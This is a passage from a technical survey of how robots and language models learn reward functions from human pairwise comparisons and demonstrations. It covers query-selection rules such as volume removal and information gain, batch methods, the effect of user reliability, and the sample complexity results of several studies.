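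One proposal is to compare single actions instead of whole trajectories. Total reward can vary widely between trajectories, while one action usually changes it by much less. With β = 1, the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope is about 22,000 at a reward difference of 10 but only 9.5 at a difference of 2. The guarantee for actions depends on how much reward a single action can gain or lose, assuming the robot behaves as well as possible afterwards. This improves the guarantee but makes the question harder for the user, who has to judge the action's effect without seeing the rest of the trajectory.

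*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential dependence in a different setting, the training of language models on comparisons between two responses. Many methods generate one response with the model being trained and the other with a fixed earlier model. As training proceeds, the new model wins nearly every comparison, so the results no longer show how it could improve.

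The researchers solve this by replacing the opponent at intervals. In each interval, the model trains against the version of itself from the end of the previous interval, so it gains a roughly constant amount of reward before its wins become uninformative. After about R intervals, where R is the size of the reward range, the opponent is good enough for comparisons against it to reveal the remaining differences. The number of comparisons required grows with R⁷ instead of exponentially. The main proof assumes that the probability of each answer is a linear function of known features, but the researchers then relax this assumption.

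R⁷ still grows quickly. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than e^R only once R exceeds about 21, where a user would prefer the worst response to the best less than once in a billion times. The principle of updating the opponent is more persuasive than the formula. To test this principle, Chen and colleagues trained a language model with both responses from its latest version, or with one from the initial version. Between the second and third rounds, the win rate against the initial model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% with the updated opponent and from 86.8% to 89.4% with the fixed one.

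The full method beat two existing ones on all the main chat benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. On new prompts from the same source as the training prompts, its win rate was 73.3%, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for the other two. The training labels came from a reward model, a network trained to predict preferences, rather than from people answering during the experiment, so the gains are weak evidence of how many human answers the method would save.

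A robot should ask users to compare good trajectories that have similar rewards but differ as much as possible in their features.

### The objection that numerical rewards are no faster

Several theorists argue that learning from comparisons need not be any slower than learning from numerical rewards. They study reinforcement learning, in which the robot has to learn how the world responds to its actions by trying them. Usually the robot receives a numerical reward after each step. The theorists ask how much longer learning takes if it receives only comparisons.

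Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, study a world with S possible states, A actions and tasks that last H steps. Their method works backwards from the last step. In each state it runs a tournament between actions, comparing what happens when the robot tries each one and then follows the best behaviour found so far. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it comes within ε of the best possible reward after

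H²SA/ε²

comparisons. The best guarantee known at the time for learning from numerical rewards required the same number of complete attempts at the task.

The equivalence is real, but both numbers can be huge. With 20 states, four actions, five steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 200,000. A robot with a sensor that measures reward can make 200,000 attempts in simulation overnight, while a person who answers every 12 seconds would need 667 hours to make as many comparisons. In practice, far fewer can be enough. With between two and eight attempts per non-final state, Xu and colleagues' method found better behaviour in simulated tests than two earlier methods.

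The equality also leaves out the robot's exploration steps, which Xu and colleagues count separately because human answers are usually harder to get. To keep the number of comparisons this low, the robot has to take about S/ε times as many steps as the best reward-based method when ε is small. A second version of their method needs fewer steps but more comparisons.

They also have to assume that the better behaviour wins more comparisons than it loses, by a margin that grows with its advantage. This assumption can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In their example, one behaviour earns a reward of 1 a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses nine out of ten comparisons, even when every comparison is judged correctly.

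Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, extend the argument to many more settings by converting comparisons into numerical rewards for an ordinary learning algorithm. When the algorithm needs a trajectory's reward, their method checks whether all the reward functions that fit the person's earlier answers roughly agree. If they do, it returns a reward without asking the person. If they don't, the person compares the trajectory many times with one fixed reference trajectory, and the method converts the share of wins into a reward.

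The learning algorithm then needs exactly as many trials in the world as it would with real rewards. The number of human answers does not grow with the number of trials, only with the complexity of the reward function. This is why Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons add little or no cost. But they count the human answers separately, and the guarantee for those grows with

d² / (α²g²),

where d is about the number of features, g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the choice curve. For seven features and g = 0.1, even the largest α possible with β = 1, which is 1/4, gives about 78,000 answers before constants and logarithms. A wide range of rewards makes α exponentially small and the number correspondingly larger. This is a guarantee that covers bad cases, so a real robot may need far fewer, but it leaves the human cost as the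 expensive part.

The two sides therefore count different things. Those who favor comparisons mainly count the trials a robot needs to learn how the world works, and that number is large whatever form the feedback takes. Their critics assume the robot can already plan, and count how many times a person has to answer. A self-driving car with a good traffic simulator is closer to the second situation, so the equivalence does little to reduce the number of questions its passenger has to answer.

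Zhan and colleagues make the separation useful in practice. Their robot first explores without feedback, collecting pairs of trajectories that cover the feature space, and a person then answers all the questions. The person never has to wait for the robot to explore, and another user can answer questions about the same trajectories. The number of answers needed depends on the complexity of the reward function, not on the environment. However, the robot cannot reduce that number by choosing each question based on earlier answers.

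### Neural-network rewards need hundreds or thousands of answers

All the figures for seven features depend on the designer having already supplied the right features. A neural network can learn a reward directly from the robot's states and actions, so the designer doesn't have to supply features, but the network then has to learn far more from the answers.

The best-known early example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* by Christiano and colleagues (2017). People gave about 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The clips were only a second or two long, so each answer was quick.

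Recent robot research allows a similar number of comparisons or more. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on ten manipulation tasks, with a limit on the number of comparisons for each. They took their main limits from common practice in the field. The success rates below are averages over all of training, including the early stages when the robot could do very little, so they understate its final performance.

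| Task | Comparisons allowed | Average success during training |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 500 | 98% |
| Pressing a handle | 1,000 | 93% |
| Opening a door | 2,000 | 71% |
| Opening a drawer | 5,000 | 78% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 5,000 | 36% |
| Hammering | 10,000 | 30% |

A simulated user gave all of these answers by applying the task's true reward function. At 12 seconds each, 500 answers would take a person an hour and 40 minutes, and 10,000 would take 33 hours. People might answer faster because each clip lasted only ten time steps, but they would make mistakes that the simulated user did not. The researchers set the budgets as limits and did not measure the smallest number of answers that would work. Nabail and colleagues found that their method remained effective on two tasks when they cut the budget.

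The counting argument does not transfer directly to networks, because the number of weights is a poor guide to how many comparisons a network needs. Even 10,000 error-free answers provide at most 10,000 bits, far too few to determine every weight in a typical network. They do not need to, because enormous numbers of different weight settings produce nearly the same reward function, and the network's tendency to learn smooth functions settles much of what the answers leave open.

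The robot also learns to act while it learns the reward. A network trained on clumsy early attempts at hammering has few examples of good hammering to learn from, so it may score the robot's later movements wrongly. Users therefore have to compare new trajectories as the robot improves, whereas seven fixed weights, once learned, apply to every trajectory the robot can produce.

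## Choosing which two trajectories to show

A user's mistakes limit how fast the robot can learn in the long run, and poorly chosen pairs slow it further. In active selection, the robot scores many possible pairs and shows the one whose answer should provide the most information, up to the limit of one bit. How well this works depends on the scoring rule, and a popular early rule gives its highest score to a useless question.

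### Volume removal and identical trajectories

Volume removal, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, scores a pair by how much of the belief the answer should remove. If the robot expects the user to pick the first trajectory with probability p, the update after that choice keeps a share p of the belief and removes 1 − p. The other choice removes p. The expected share removed is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

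This score is highest when p = 1/2. For a user who never errs, a score of 1/2 means the answer will rule out half of the belief. But p is also 1/2 when the two trajectories are identical, because every possible user would then choose at random. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that such a pair always reaches the maximum score, so no pair of different trajectories can score higher.

Their printed proof averages the squared probabilities over the candidate weights, while their algorithm squares the average. Identical trajectories reach the maximum under both formulas.

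Volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues explain that a search through continuous trajectories usually gets stuck before it reaches the highest-scoring pair, and the pairs where it stops tend to be more informative than that one.

Nearly identical trajectories cause the same problem. In the paper's example, a household robot is learning how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is equally likely to be her favourite. Volume removal can lead the robot to ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. An accurate answer would halve the range, but she can't see the difference between the two speeds.

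Suppose her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second between the robot's speed and her ideal, and β = 1. She picks the better of 4.9 and 5.1 m/s only 55% of the time, so her answer carries about 0.007 bits. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s carries about 0.76 bits, over a hundred times as much, but volume removal gives both questions the same score because they split the range at the same point.

### Scoring pairs by information gain

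Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the pair with the highest information gain, which subtracts the user's own uncertainty from the robot's uncertainty about her answer. The subtraction penalises any question she could not answer confidently. The robot estimates the gain from samples:

1. It draws M sets of weights from its current belief, so likely weights appear more often.
2. For each pair of trajectories, it calculates how likely a user with each sampled set of weights would be to give each answer.
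3. It averages these probabilities over the samples to get its own prediction of the answer.
4. It scores the pair with the formula below.
5. It shows the user the pair with the highest score, updates its belief after her answer and draws new samples.

The formula is

information gain ≈ (1/M) Σ P(answer | w) log₂ [P(answer | w) / average P(answer)],

where the sum runs over both answers and all M samples. A pair scores well if the individual probabilities are far from their average.

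In the car example, three answers narrowed the passenger's direction to between 45° and 90°. Suppose the robot samples the directions 50°, 60°, 70° and 80° and assumes β = 12. It considers a pair in which one trajectory is better by 1 on speed and worse by 0.41 on distance from other cars. Users with these directions would pick the faster trajectory 98%, 85%, 36% and 6% of the time, an average of 56%. The next table compares this pair with two others.

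| Pair | Average chance of the first answer | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain in speed, smaller loss in distance | 56% | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Following or crawling | 59% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Two identical trajectories | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

Volume removal gives the three pairs nearly equal scores and ranks the useless one first. Information gain scores the widely separated pair about six times as high as the pair of following and crawling, whose rewards are too close for the passenger to judge reliably.

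Both rules use the same probabilities, so information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. Both can still take a lot. Bıyık and colleagues used 100 samples and 500,000 pairs in their main simulations, so choosing each question required computing 50 million probabilities.

### One question at a time

Finding the most informative series of questions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. The robot therefore chooses greedily, picking the most informative next question each time, even though that question may not belong to the best series.

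Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee for this shortcut. If the robot chooses from a finite set of pairs and its samples introduce no error, greedily chosen questions provide at least 1 − ε of the information in the best series after ln(1/ε) times as many questions. This means they provide at least 63% of the information with the same number of questions and at least 95% with three times as many.

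The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds less information on average if the robot has already asked others. But the theorem it uses covers sets of questions chosen in advance, whereas the robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answer. A surprising answer can make the next question more informative. In the earlier example with two candidates at 90% and 10%, a question to a user who is right nine times in ten was expected to give 0.21 bits. If her answer supports the unlikely candidate, both move to 50%, and asking again is expected to give 0.53 bits.

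### When to stop asking

Each question also burdens the user, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from its information gain and stop when no available question has a positive score. The penalty can represent the user's time, repetition or how hard the question is to interpret. With a fixed penalty of 0.05 bits, the robot would stop asking the noisy seven-feature user from the previous section before its error fell to 0.1, because each of her answers would by then carry at most about 0.03 bits.

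They describe this stopping rule as optimal, but their proof compares stopping only with asking a fixed number of further questions. A robot that can reconsider after every answer can sometimes do better. Suppose each question in the two-candidate example carries a penalty of 0.25 bits. The robot would stop under this rule, because asking would lose 0.04 bits on average. But there is an 18% chance of a surprising answer, and a second question would then gain 0.28 bits after its penalty. Asking once, and again only after a surprise, gains about 0.01 bits on average. The difference is small, so the rule is still a sensible approximation.

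It is harder to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues chose this value by finding where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested it on 100 others. The stopping rule came close to the best possible balance between information and the user's time in all four tasks. A designer cannot choose the value this way for real users, because doing so requires knowing their true weights.

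One version of the cost function favoured pairs that differed much more in one feature than in any other. Information gain alone treats every pair with a large reward difference as easy, even if the user has to weigh several features to see that difference.

### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. For each task, they drew 100 random reward functions and simulated noisily rational answers. Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four tasks. It was also faster when users could answer "about equal", an option that stops identical trajectories from being the best choice under volume removal.

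The table shows the average number of wrong answers per simulated user.

| Task | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with "about equal" | Volume removal, with "about equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Reaching | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

When users had to pick one of the two trajectories, they gave 31% to 53% fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal. The reduction was greatest in the early questions, when the robot had little other evidence to correct a mistake. Random pairs produced only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so most of the difference came from the difficulty of volume removal's questions.

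The simulated users made mistakes according to the same formula the robot used to choose its questions, so Bıyık and colleagues also tested real people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each participant first ranked the features by importance, then answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one.

Participants rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. They were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the two trajectories in these questions apart, and this difference was significant in driving and tossing. Participants then compared a trajectory planned with the weights learned through information gain to one planned with the weights learned under the other rule, and significantly preferred the first in both simulations. The researchers skipped this comparison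 on the physical arm because planning the trajectories would have taken too long.

These results are good evidence against volume removal. They are weaker evidence that information gain works better than simpler rules, because participants did not also answer randomly chosen questions as a baseline. Ranking the features beforehand may also have made participants more consistent than ordinary users.

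### Informative questions can show poor behaviour

Selecting pairs by information gain favours trajectories that have equal rewards under the robot's current weights but very different rewards under the user's. These two criteria conflict late in learning, when trajectories with equal rewards under the robot's weights also have similar rewards under the user's.

Before that point, the robot can partly satisfy both. Dennler and colleagues explain that trajectories with equal estimated rewards lie on a flat surface at right angles to the estimated weights, and that the robot should pick trajectories far apart on that surface. If the true weights differ even slightly from the estimate, the large distance between the trajectories makes their true rewards noticeably different.

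Dennler and colleagues point out that as the estimate improves, these trajectories become nearly perpendicular to the true weights, so their rewards are close to zero. The user therefore keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and may conclude that the robot isn't learning.

Two excellent trajectories can also have equal rewards, but excellent trajectories tend to resemble one another. Suppose the possible feature lists fill a ball and rewards run from −1 to 1. Two trajectories that both have reward r can be at most 2√(1 − r²) apart, compared with 2 when r is zero. The information in a near-tie grows with the square of the distance between the trajectories, so showing only pairs with a reward of 0.8 gives 36% as much information per answer as showing pairs with a reward of zero. The robot would need almost three times as many answers to learn as much.

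Dennler and colleagues accept some of this loss in their method, CMA-ES-IG. It samples trajectories near the best ones found so far, groups them by similarity and shows the centre of each group. The options therefore improve over time but remain easy to tell apart. The researchers tested it with rankings of several trajectories rather than pairs, but the geometry is the same.

In simulations with 100 users ranking four trajectories at a time, choosing trajectories purely by information gain gave more accurate estimates of the reward weights than CMA-ES-IG with four features, but less accurate ones with 32. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, averaged over 30 rounds, was 0.93 for information gain and 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG with four features, and 0.37 and 0.52 with 32. Information gain may have done worse with 32 features because finding the best question and representing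 the belief with samples both become harder as the number of features grows.

Fourteen people then used the methods to teach a robot arm to hand over objects and a small tabletop robot to express emotions. They rated how much the robot seemed to adapt on a scale from 0 to 8, giving CMA-ES-IG 5.18 and pure information gain 4.48. They ranked information gain last of the three methods even though its questions were not significantly harder than those from CMA-ES-IG, so easy, informative questions are not enough to make teaching satisfying.

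### Waiting for the next question

Choosing a question also takes computing time. In the same simulations, choosing by information gain took 0.4 seconds per question with four features and 6.3 seconds with 32. It can take far longer when the robot searches through all physically possible movements. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports average times per question of 36 seconds for driving, 46 for tossing, 69 for landing a spacecraft and 146 for a swimming robot. If a user needs 12 seconds to answer and waits 36 for the next question, 20 driving questions take 16 minutes instead of four. Participants in the 2019 study by Palan and colleagues complained about such delays.

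The robot can save time by choosing several questions at once. Biyik and colleagues chose batches of ten from a prepared set of 500,000 pairs, and choosing took about three seconds per question. They acknowledge that their comparison with a one-at-a-time method may favour batches, because that method searched continuous trajectories instead of a prepared set. Batches still reduce computation, because the robot scores pairs and updates its belief only once every ten answers. Several people with similar preferences can also answer a batch's questions in parallel.

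The robot can't simply take the ten highest-scoring pairs, because they may all ask nearly the same thing. Nor can it check every combination. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from even 200. The method that worked best in most tasks uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. In a simple version, two questions with information gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity s receive a joint score of

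g₁² g₂² (1 − s²).

A pair of questions worth 0.5 bits each, with a similarity of 0.95, scores 0.006. A pair worth 0.4 bits each, with a similarity of 0.1, scores 0.025, so the robot ranks this less informative but more varied pair higher. The robot builds the batch by adding one question at a time.

Biyik and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated users in each of five tasks. The users never made mistakes, although the robot allowed for mistakes. The determinantal method learned significantly faster than the other batch methods in four tasks. In the spacecraft task, a simpler method did best. It repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and removes the less informative one. Over the first four minutes of computing time, the determinantal method made more progress than random questions, many of which were redundant, and more than one-at-a-time selection.

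Larger batches waste more questions, because the robot can't use the first answer in a batch to improve the second question. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them later, because the robot learns most from the early answers.

Ten people also answered 150 questions for each of two tasks, in batches chosen by volume removal. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 were enough to learn to toss an object as the user wanted. No participants answered randomly chosen questions, so the study shows that the approach works with people but not how many answers it saved.

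### Dependence on the assumed β

A robot that maximizes information gain avoids close calls only because it expects the user to make mistakes on them. If it assumes that she never errs, her uncertainty drops out of the calculation, and all even splits look equally good. In the household example, a robot that assumes β = 50 would expect more than 0.99 bits from the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, but if the user's β is really 1, her answer carries 0.007 bits. Overestimating β therefore makes the robot ask bad questions as well as trust the answers too much.

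A robot that assumes too low a β tends to choose pairs of trajectories that are as different as possible. This does less harm under the standard model, but people may find such pairs hard to compare.

Bıyık and colleagues list dependence on the user model as a limitation and show how a robot could learn β, the user's reliability, along with the weights. The exact calculation needs a separate set of weight samples for every candidate value of β, so 100 samples become 10,000. A version that takes less computation treats β as another unknown to learn, but the robot may then use questions to measure the user's reliability instead of her preferences.

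### How much selection could save over random pairs

The robot could avoid this computation by showing random pairs. How many more questions it would then need depends on how reliable the user is and how much the two trajectories in each random pair differ. The Fisher information in the previous section gives a rough figure for seven features, once the robot's estimate is close to the true weights. This figure assumes that the trajectories in random pairs differ in random directions and that ideal pairs are ties.

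| β × largest feature difference | Distance between random trajectories | Random questions per ideal question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | same as ideal pairs | 1.6 |
| 4 | half that of ideal pairs | 5 |
| 16 | same as ideal pairs | 4.4 |

With a noisy user, random pairs are almost as good as ideal ones if the trajectories are equally far apart, so most of the benefit of choosing pairs comes from showing larger differences. With a reliable user, the direction of the difference matters more, because most random pairs are obvious to her and her answers reveal little. A real robot would benefit less than the table suggests, because it has to estimate the weights.

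### Three methods from 2026

Recent work has changed how the robot represents its belief, which situations it shows, and what it asks about first. None of the three methods below has a single summary figure for how many questions it saves compared with random pairs.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) applies information gain to rewards learned by neural networks. Estimating the gain requires samples from the belief over the network's weights. Storing that belief takes a lot of memory because it includes how the weights vary together. Two layers of 64 units are connected by 4,096 weights, and a table covering every pair of those weights has almost 17 million entries.

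Zhou and Biyik reduce the belief to 200 dimensions, so the table has only 40,000 entries. They first train the network briefly on a small set of answers and record how its weights change. The main directions of change define the 200-dimensional space, and Zhou and Biyik assume that good reward functions lie within it. After each answer, the robot updates a bell-shaped belief over that space with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects. To score a question, it draws 100 points from the belief and turns each into a complete network.

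The researchers tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions per task and noisy, computer-generated answers. It trained about five times as fast as the usual alternative, an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Averaged over the tasks, it predicted new answers at least as well as four alternatives, even when it asked random questions, so part of the improvement comes from the new belief rather than better question selection. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random questions with all five methods. With answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted well, probably because the crowd had no single set of preferences.

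*CRED* changes the environment as well as the trajectories. On an empty road, no pair can reveal how much a passenger cares about distance from other cars, so the robot should show trajectories on a hypothetical road with traffic. For each hypothetical environment, it samples several different sets of weights from its belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the most informative pair. An outer search looks for the environment whose best pair is most informative. Both trajectories are good behaviour for some plausible user, so they are easier to interpret than random movements.

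With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards passed 0.95 within four questions in a spacecraft task and ten in a tabletop task. In a user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method, following preferences the researchers had given them. The main baseline used information gain to choose among random movements in random environments.

| Task | Median correlation, *CRED* | Median correlation, random movements and environments |
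|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Delivering food through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 |

The difference was significant only for the delivery task. Participants also reported a lower workload with *CRED*. But the comparison method had matched or beaten *CRED* in the simulated delivery task, where random movements covered a wide range of features. *CRED* may therefore have done better with people partly because its questions were clearer, which matters less to simulated users. Its nested search also takes more computation, which could make users wait longer between questions.

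*Asking Smarter Questions* starts with demonstrations, then uses comparisons to learn what the demonstrations didn't teach. The robot sorts the features into those the user demonstrated well, those the user neglected and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. Its uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them.

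In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the researchers tried 20 combinations of neglected features. After five questions, the robot's chosen trajectories earned 13.0% more reward on average than with standard information gain, which also started from the demonstrations. After ten questions, the advantage was 11.3%. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in one combination. Standard information gain did worse because its initial estimates of the neglected features were overconfident, and its first questions were needed to correct them.

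The 12 participants in the user study also taught the robot significantly better with the revised belief, but the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected. In the simulations, the robot had to infer this and sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one. It then discarded correct information and needed several comparisons to relearn it.

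## How comparisons and demonstrations differ in what they convey

Each answer to a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit on average, however well the robot chooses the pairs. A demonstration can carry far more, because the user picks one trajectory out of all those the robot could perform. How much of that information the robot gets depends on how well the user can control it.

### Choosing from two trajectories or from all of them

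Jeon and colleagues describe each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, it contains every feasible trajectory, although nobody lists them for the user. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same two sets. The noisily rational model extends to a set of any size:

P(option chosen) = exp(β × its reward) / [sum of exp(β × reward) over all options].

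A comparison can be modeled as a demonstration chosen from only two options. If the user never errs, the trajectory she demonstrates is at least as good as every alternative, so one demonstration from a set of 100 gives the results of 99 comparisons. A choice among 100 options can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that crosses a room with a rug. A user compares a path over the rug with a path around it, both ending at the goal. Her answer shows whether she wants the robot to avoid the rug, but not whether she wants it to reach the goal. If she instead demonstrates the path around the rug, she also rejects paths that miss the goal and paths that graze the rug and dirty it. The robot can then infer that she wants it to reach the goal and keep the rug clean.

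The passenger with weights at 60° can demonstrate on the road where the possible trajectories are overtaking, following and crawling. Following is best only for users between 45° and 72°, so an error-free demonstration of it carries 3.8 bits. Her three error-free comparisons carried 3 bits and left a range from 45° to 90°. However, most possible users would overtake or crawl, and a demonstration on this road carries 1.3 bits when averaged over all weight directions.

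The robot can also be wrong about which options the user had. Suppose a user at 20° wants to overtake but follows because the remote control is too slow. If the robot thinks she could have overtaken, it rules out every direction below 45°, including hers. Jeon and colleagues note this risk for any set of options that the user never sees. It hardly arises with comparisons, because the robot chose both options itself.

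When the outcomes of actions are partly random, as when a car sometimes skids, a user cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance. Ghosal and colleagues therefore treat a demonstration as a series of choices between actions, each made after the user sees the result of the previous one.

### How poor control wastes a demonstration

Suppose the car's possible combinations of speed and distance fill a disc of radius 0.5. Each direction of the weights then has its own best trajectory, so an error-free demonstration reveals the user's direction exactly. For a user who makes errors, the next table compares a demonstration with the most informative first comparison, which is between two trajectories at opposite edges of the disc. The figures are calculated under the noisily rational model, starting from a uniform belief.

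| β | Demonstration (bits) | Best comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 1.68 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 2.88 | 0.97 |

As the user becomes more reliable (as β grows), the information in a comparison approaches one bit, while the information in a demonstration keeps rising. At β = 1, however, a comparison carries about twice as much information as a demonstration. A user this unreliable demonstrates by picking almost at random from the whole disc, and she often lands near the middle, where her choice gives little information about the direction she prefers. A comparison avoids this by limiting her to the two extremes.

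If the passenger compares videos at β = 12 but steers with an awkward keyboard at β = 1, one comparison carries about 20 times as much information as one demonstration.

The robot loses even more if it doesn't know that she steers badly. If it assumes β = 12 for demonstrations when the true value is 1, the average demonstration sets it back by about 2.5 bits. The same mistake is about as harmful with a comparison between the two extremes, but it is probably more common with demonstrations, because their β depends on the equipment and the user's skill as well as her judgement.

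### When comparisons carry more than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their simulated tile grid. They gave users one value of β for all kinds of feedback and calculated the information gain from the best request of each kind. Demonstrations carried the most information when β was high, but less than comparisons when β was low.

To explain this, they constructed an example in which a user cares about exactly one of N properties and either likes or dislikes it, so there are 2N possible users. For each property, the robot has two extreme options, one suited to users who like it and one to users who dislike it, and a larger number of mild options. An option that matches the user's taste earns a positive reward, an option that opposes it loses the same amount, and options about other properties all earn the same small reward. In a demonstration she can choose any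 option, while in the comparison she chooses between the two extremes of one property.

The table shows this calculation for 40 mild options per property. The extreme options earn or lose 1, the mild ones earn or lose 0.2, and options about other properties earn 0.1.

| β | Properties | Demonstration (bits) | Comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
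| 5 | 3 | 1.08 | 0.33 |

At β = 1, a user who can choose anything usually picks a mild option or one about a property she doesn't care about, because there are so many such options. Such a choice barely changes the robot's belief. The comparison removes those options, so it carries more information than a free choice.

A comparison is less informative when the robot has to guess which property to ask about. With three properties, it guesses wrong two times in three, and when it does, the user answers at random. A demonstration can reveal both which property the user cares about and what she prefers. At β = 5 and with three properties, it carries 1.08 bits, more than any comparison could. With only one property, the robot doesn't have to guess, and Ghosal and colleagues show that the comparison is then better at every β.

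A demonstration is therefore most useful when the robot is unsure about many features and the user has good control.

### Demonstrations early, comparisons later

Jeon and colleagues tested demonstrations and comparisons in runs of ten requests. Their simulated robot learned three reward weights, one for each colour channel, in grids of 25 by 25 pixels. It could ask for demonstrations only, comparisons only, or whichever it expected to narrow the possible rewards more. The robot learned on four grids, and the researchers measured its regret on another four. They averaged the results over 50 true reward functions.

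Demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards quickly at first, but later ones added little. Comparisons narrowed the set more slowly but eventually further. When the robot could choose which to request, it did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. This left fewer possible rewards and lower regret than demonstrations alone, and took fewer requests than comparisons alone.

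The car example suggests why the information from demonstrations levels off. If the passenger demonstrates following again on the same road, the robot learns nothing new, because every passenger between 45° and 72° would do the same. A comparison that splits this range at 58° would still add a bit of information.

The simulated users never made mistakes, and the robot treated each response as conclusive, so the experiment tested demonstrations under ideal conditions. The rule for choosing between a demonstration and a comparison also slightly favored demonstrations, because it scored a demonstration by the average size of the set of rewards it would leave, but a comparison by the size of the larger of the two sets its answers could leave.

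Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, prove that a robot using both demonstrations and comparisons should collect the demonstrations first. The robot can choose its comparison questions, but in their setting it has no control over what the user demonstrates. Collecting the demonstrations first lets the robot use what it learned from them to improve every question.

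Ghosal and colleagues criticize always starting with demonstrations because demonstrations from an unreliable user may not be worth requesting at all. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about the order in which to collect two kinds of feedback.

### One demonstration followed by comparisons

Palan and colleagues had already built this order into a method called DemPref. The user first demonstrates the task, and the robot uses the demonstration to form its initial belief. It then asks comparisons chosen by volume removal. The initial belief is

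belief in w ∝ exp(β × w · Φ(demonstration)),

with all weight vectors of length at most 1 equally likely beforehand. The researchers set β to 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, so the robot trusts comparisons much more.

This formula leaves out the sum over all options, so it favours weights that give the demonstrated trajectory a high reward even if they give the alternatives a higher one. The shortcut is exact if the sum is the same for all weights of equal length, as when the feature lists fill a ball centred on zero. In the car example, where no feature is negative, it can mislead the robot. A passenger at 180°, who only wants to go slowly, would crawl at a speed of 0.1. Because that speed is positive, the formula rates a passenger who only wants to go fast as more likely than her. Measuring each feature from the middle of its range would fix this case.

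Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in three simulations: driving, landing a spacecraft, and reaching for a goal with a robot arm. They measured the average cosine similarity between the robot's belief and the true weights. One demonstration and ten comparisons achieved the same similarity as 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing, and 20 in reaching. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons, which would take two to five minutes to answer at 12 seconds each.

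These savings may not carry over to real users. A planner that knew the true weights generated the demonstrations, and the comparisons-only method used volume removal, which often produces poor questions. The description of the experiment also mentions only 25 comparisons per run, so it is unclear where the figures of 30 and 35 come from.

More demonstrations did not always help. Starting with three instead of one clearly improved learning in the spacecraft task, but in the driving task it helped only for the first ten or so comparisons. In the reaching task, three demonstrations were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the robot arm, so using three made the robot more confident in the wrong weights, which the comparisons then had to correct.

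Two further simulations, on driving and the spacecraft, changed the questions. In the first, which used no demonstrations, the robot learned as much from a ranking of three trajectories as from a choice of the best of five. This is plausible because three trajectories can be ranked in six ways, so a ranking carries at most 2.6 bits, while a choice from five carries at most 2.3 bits.

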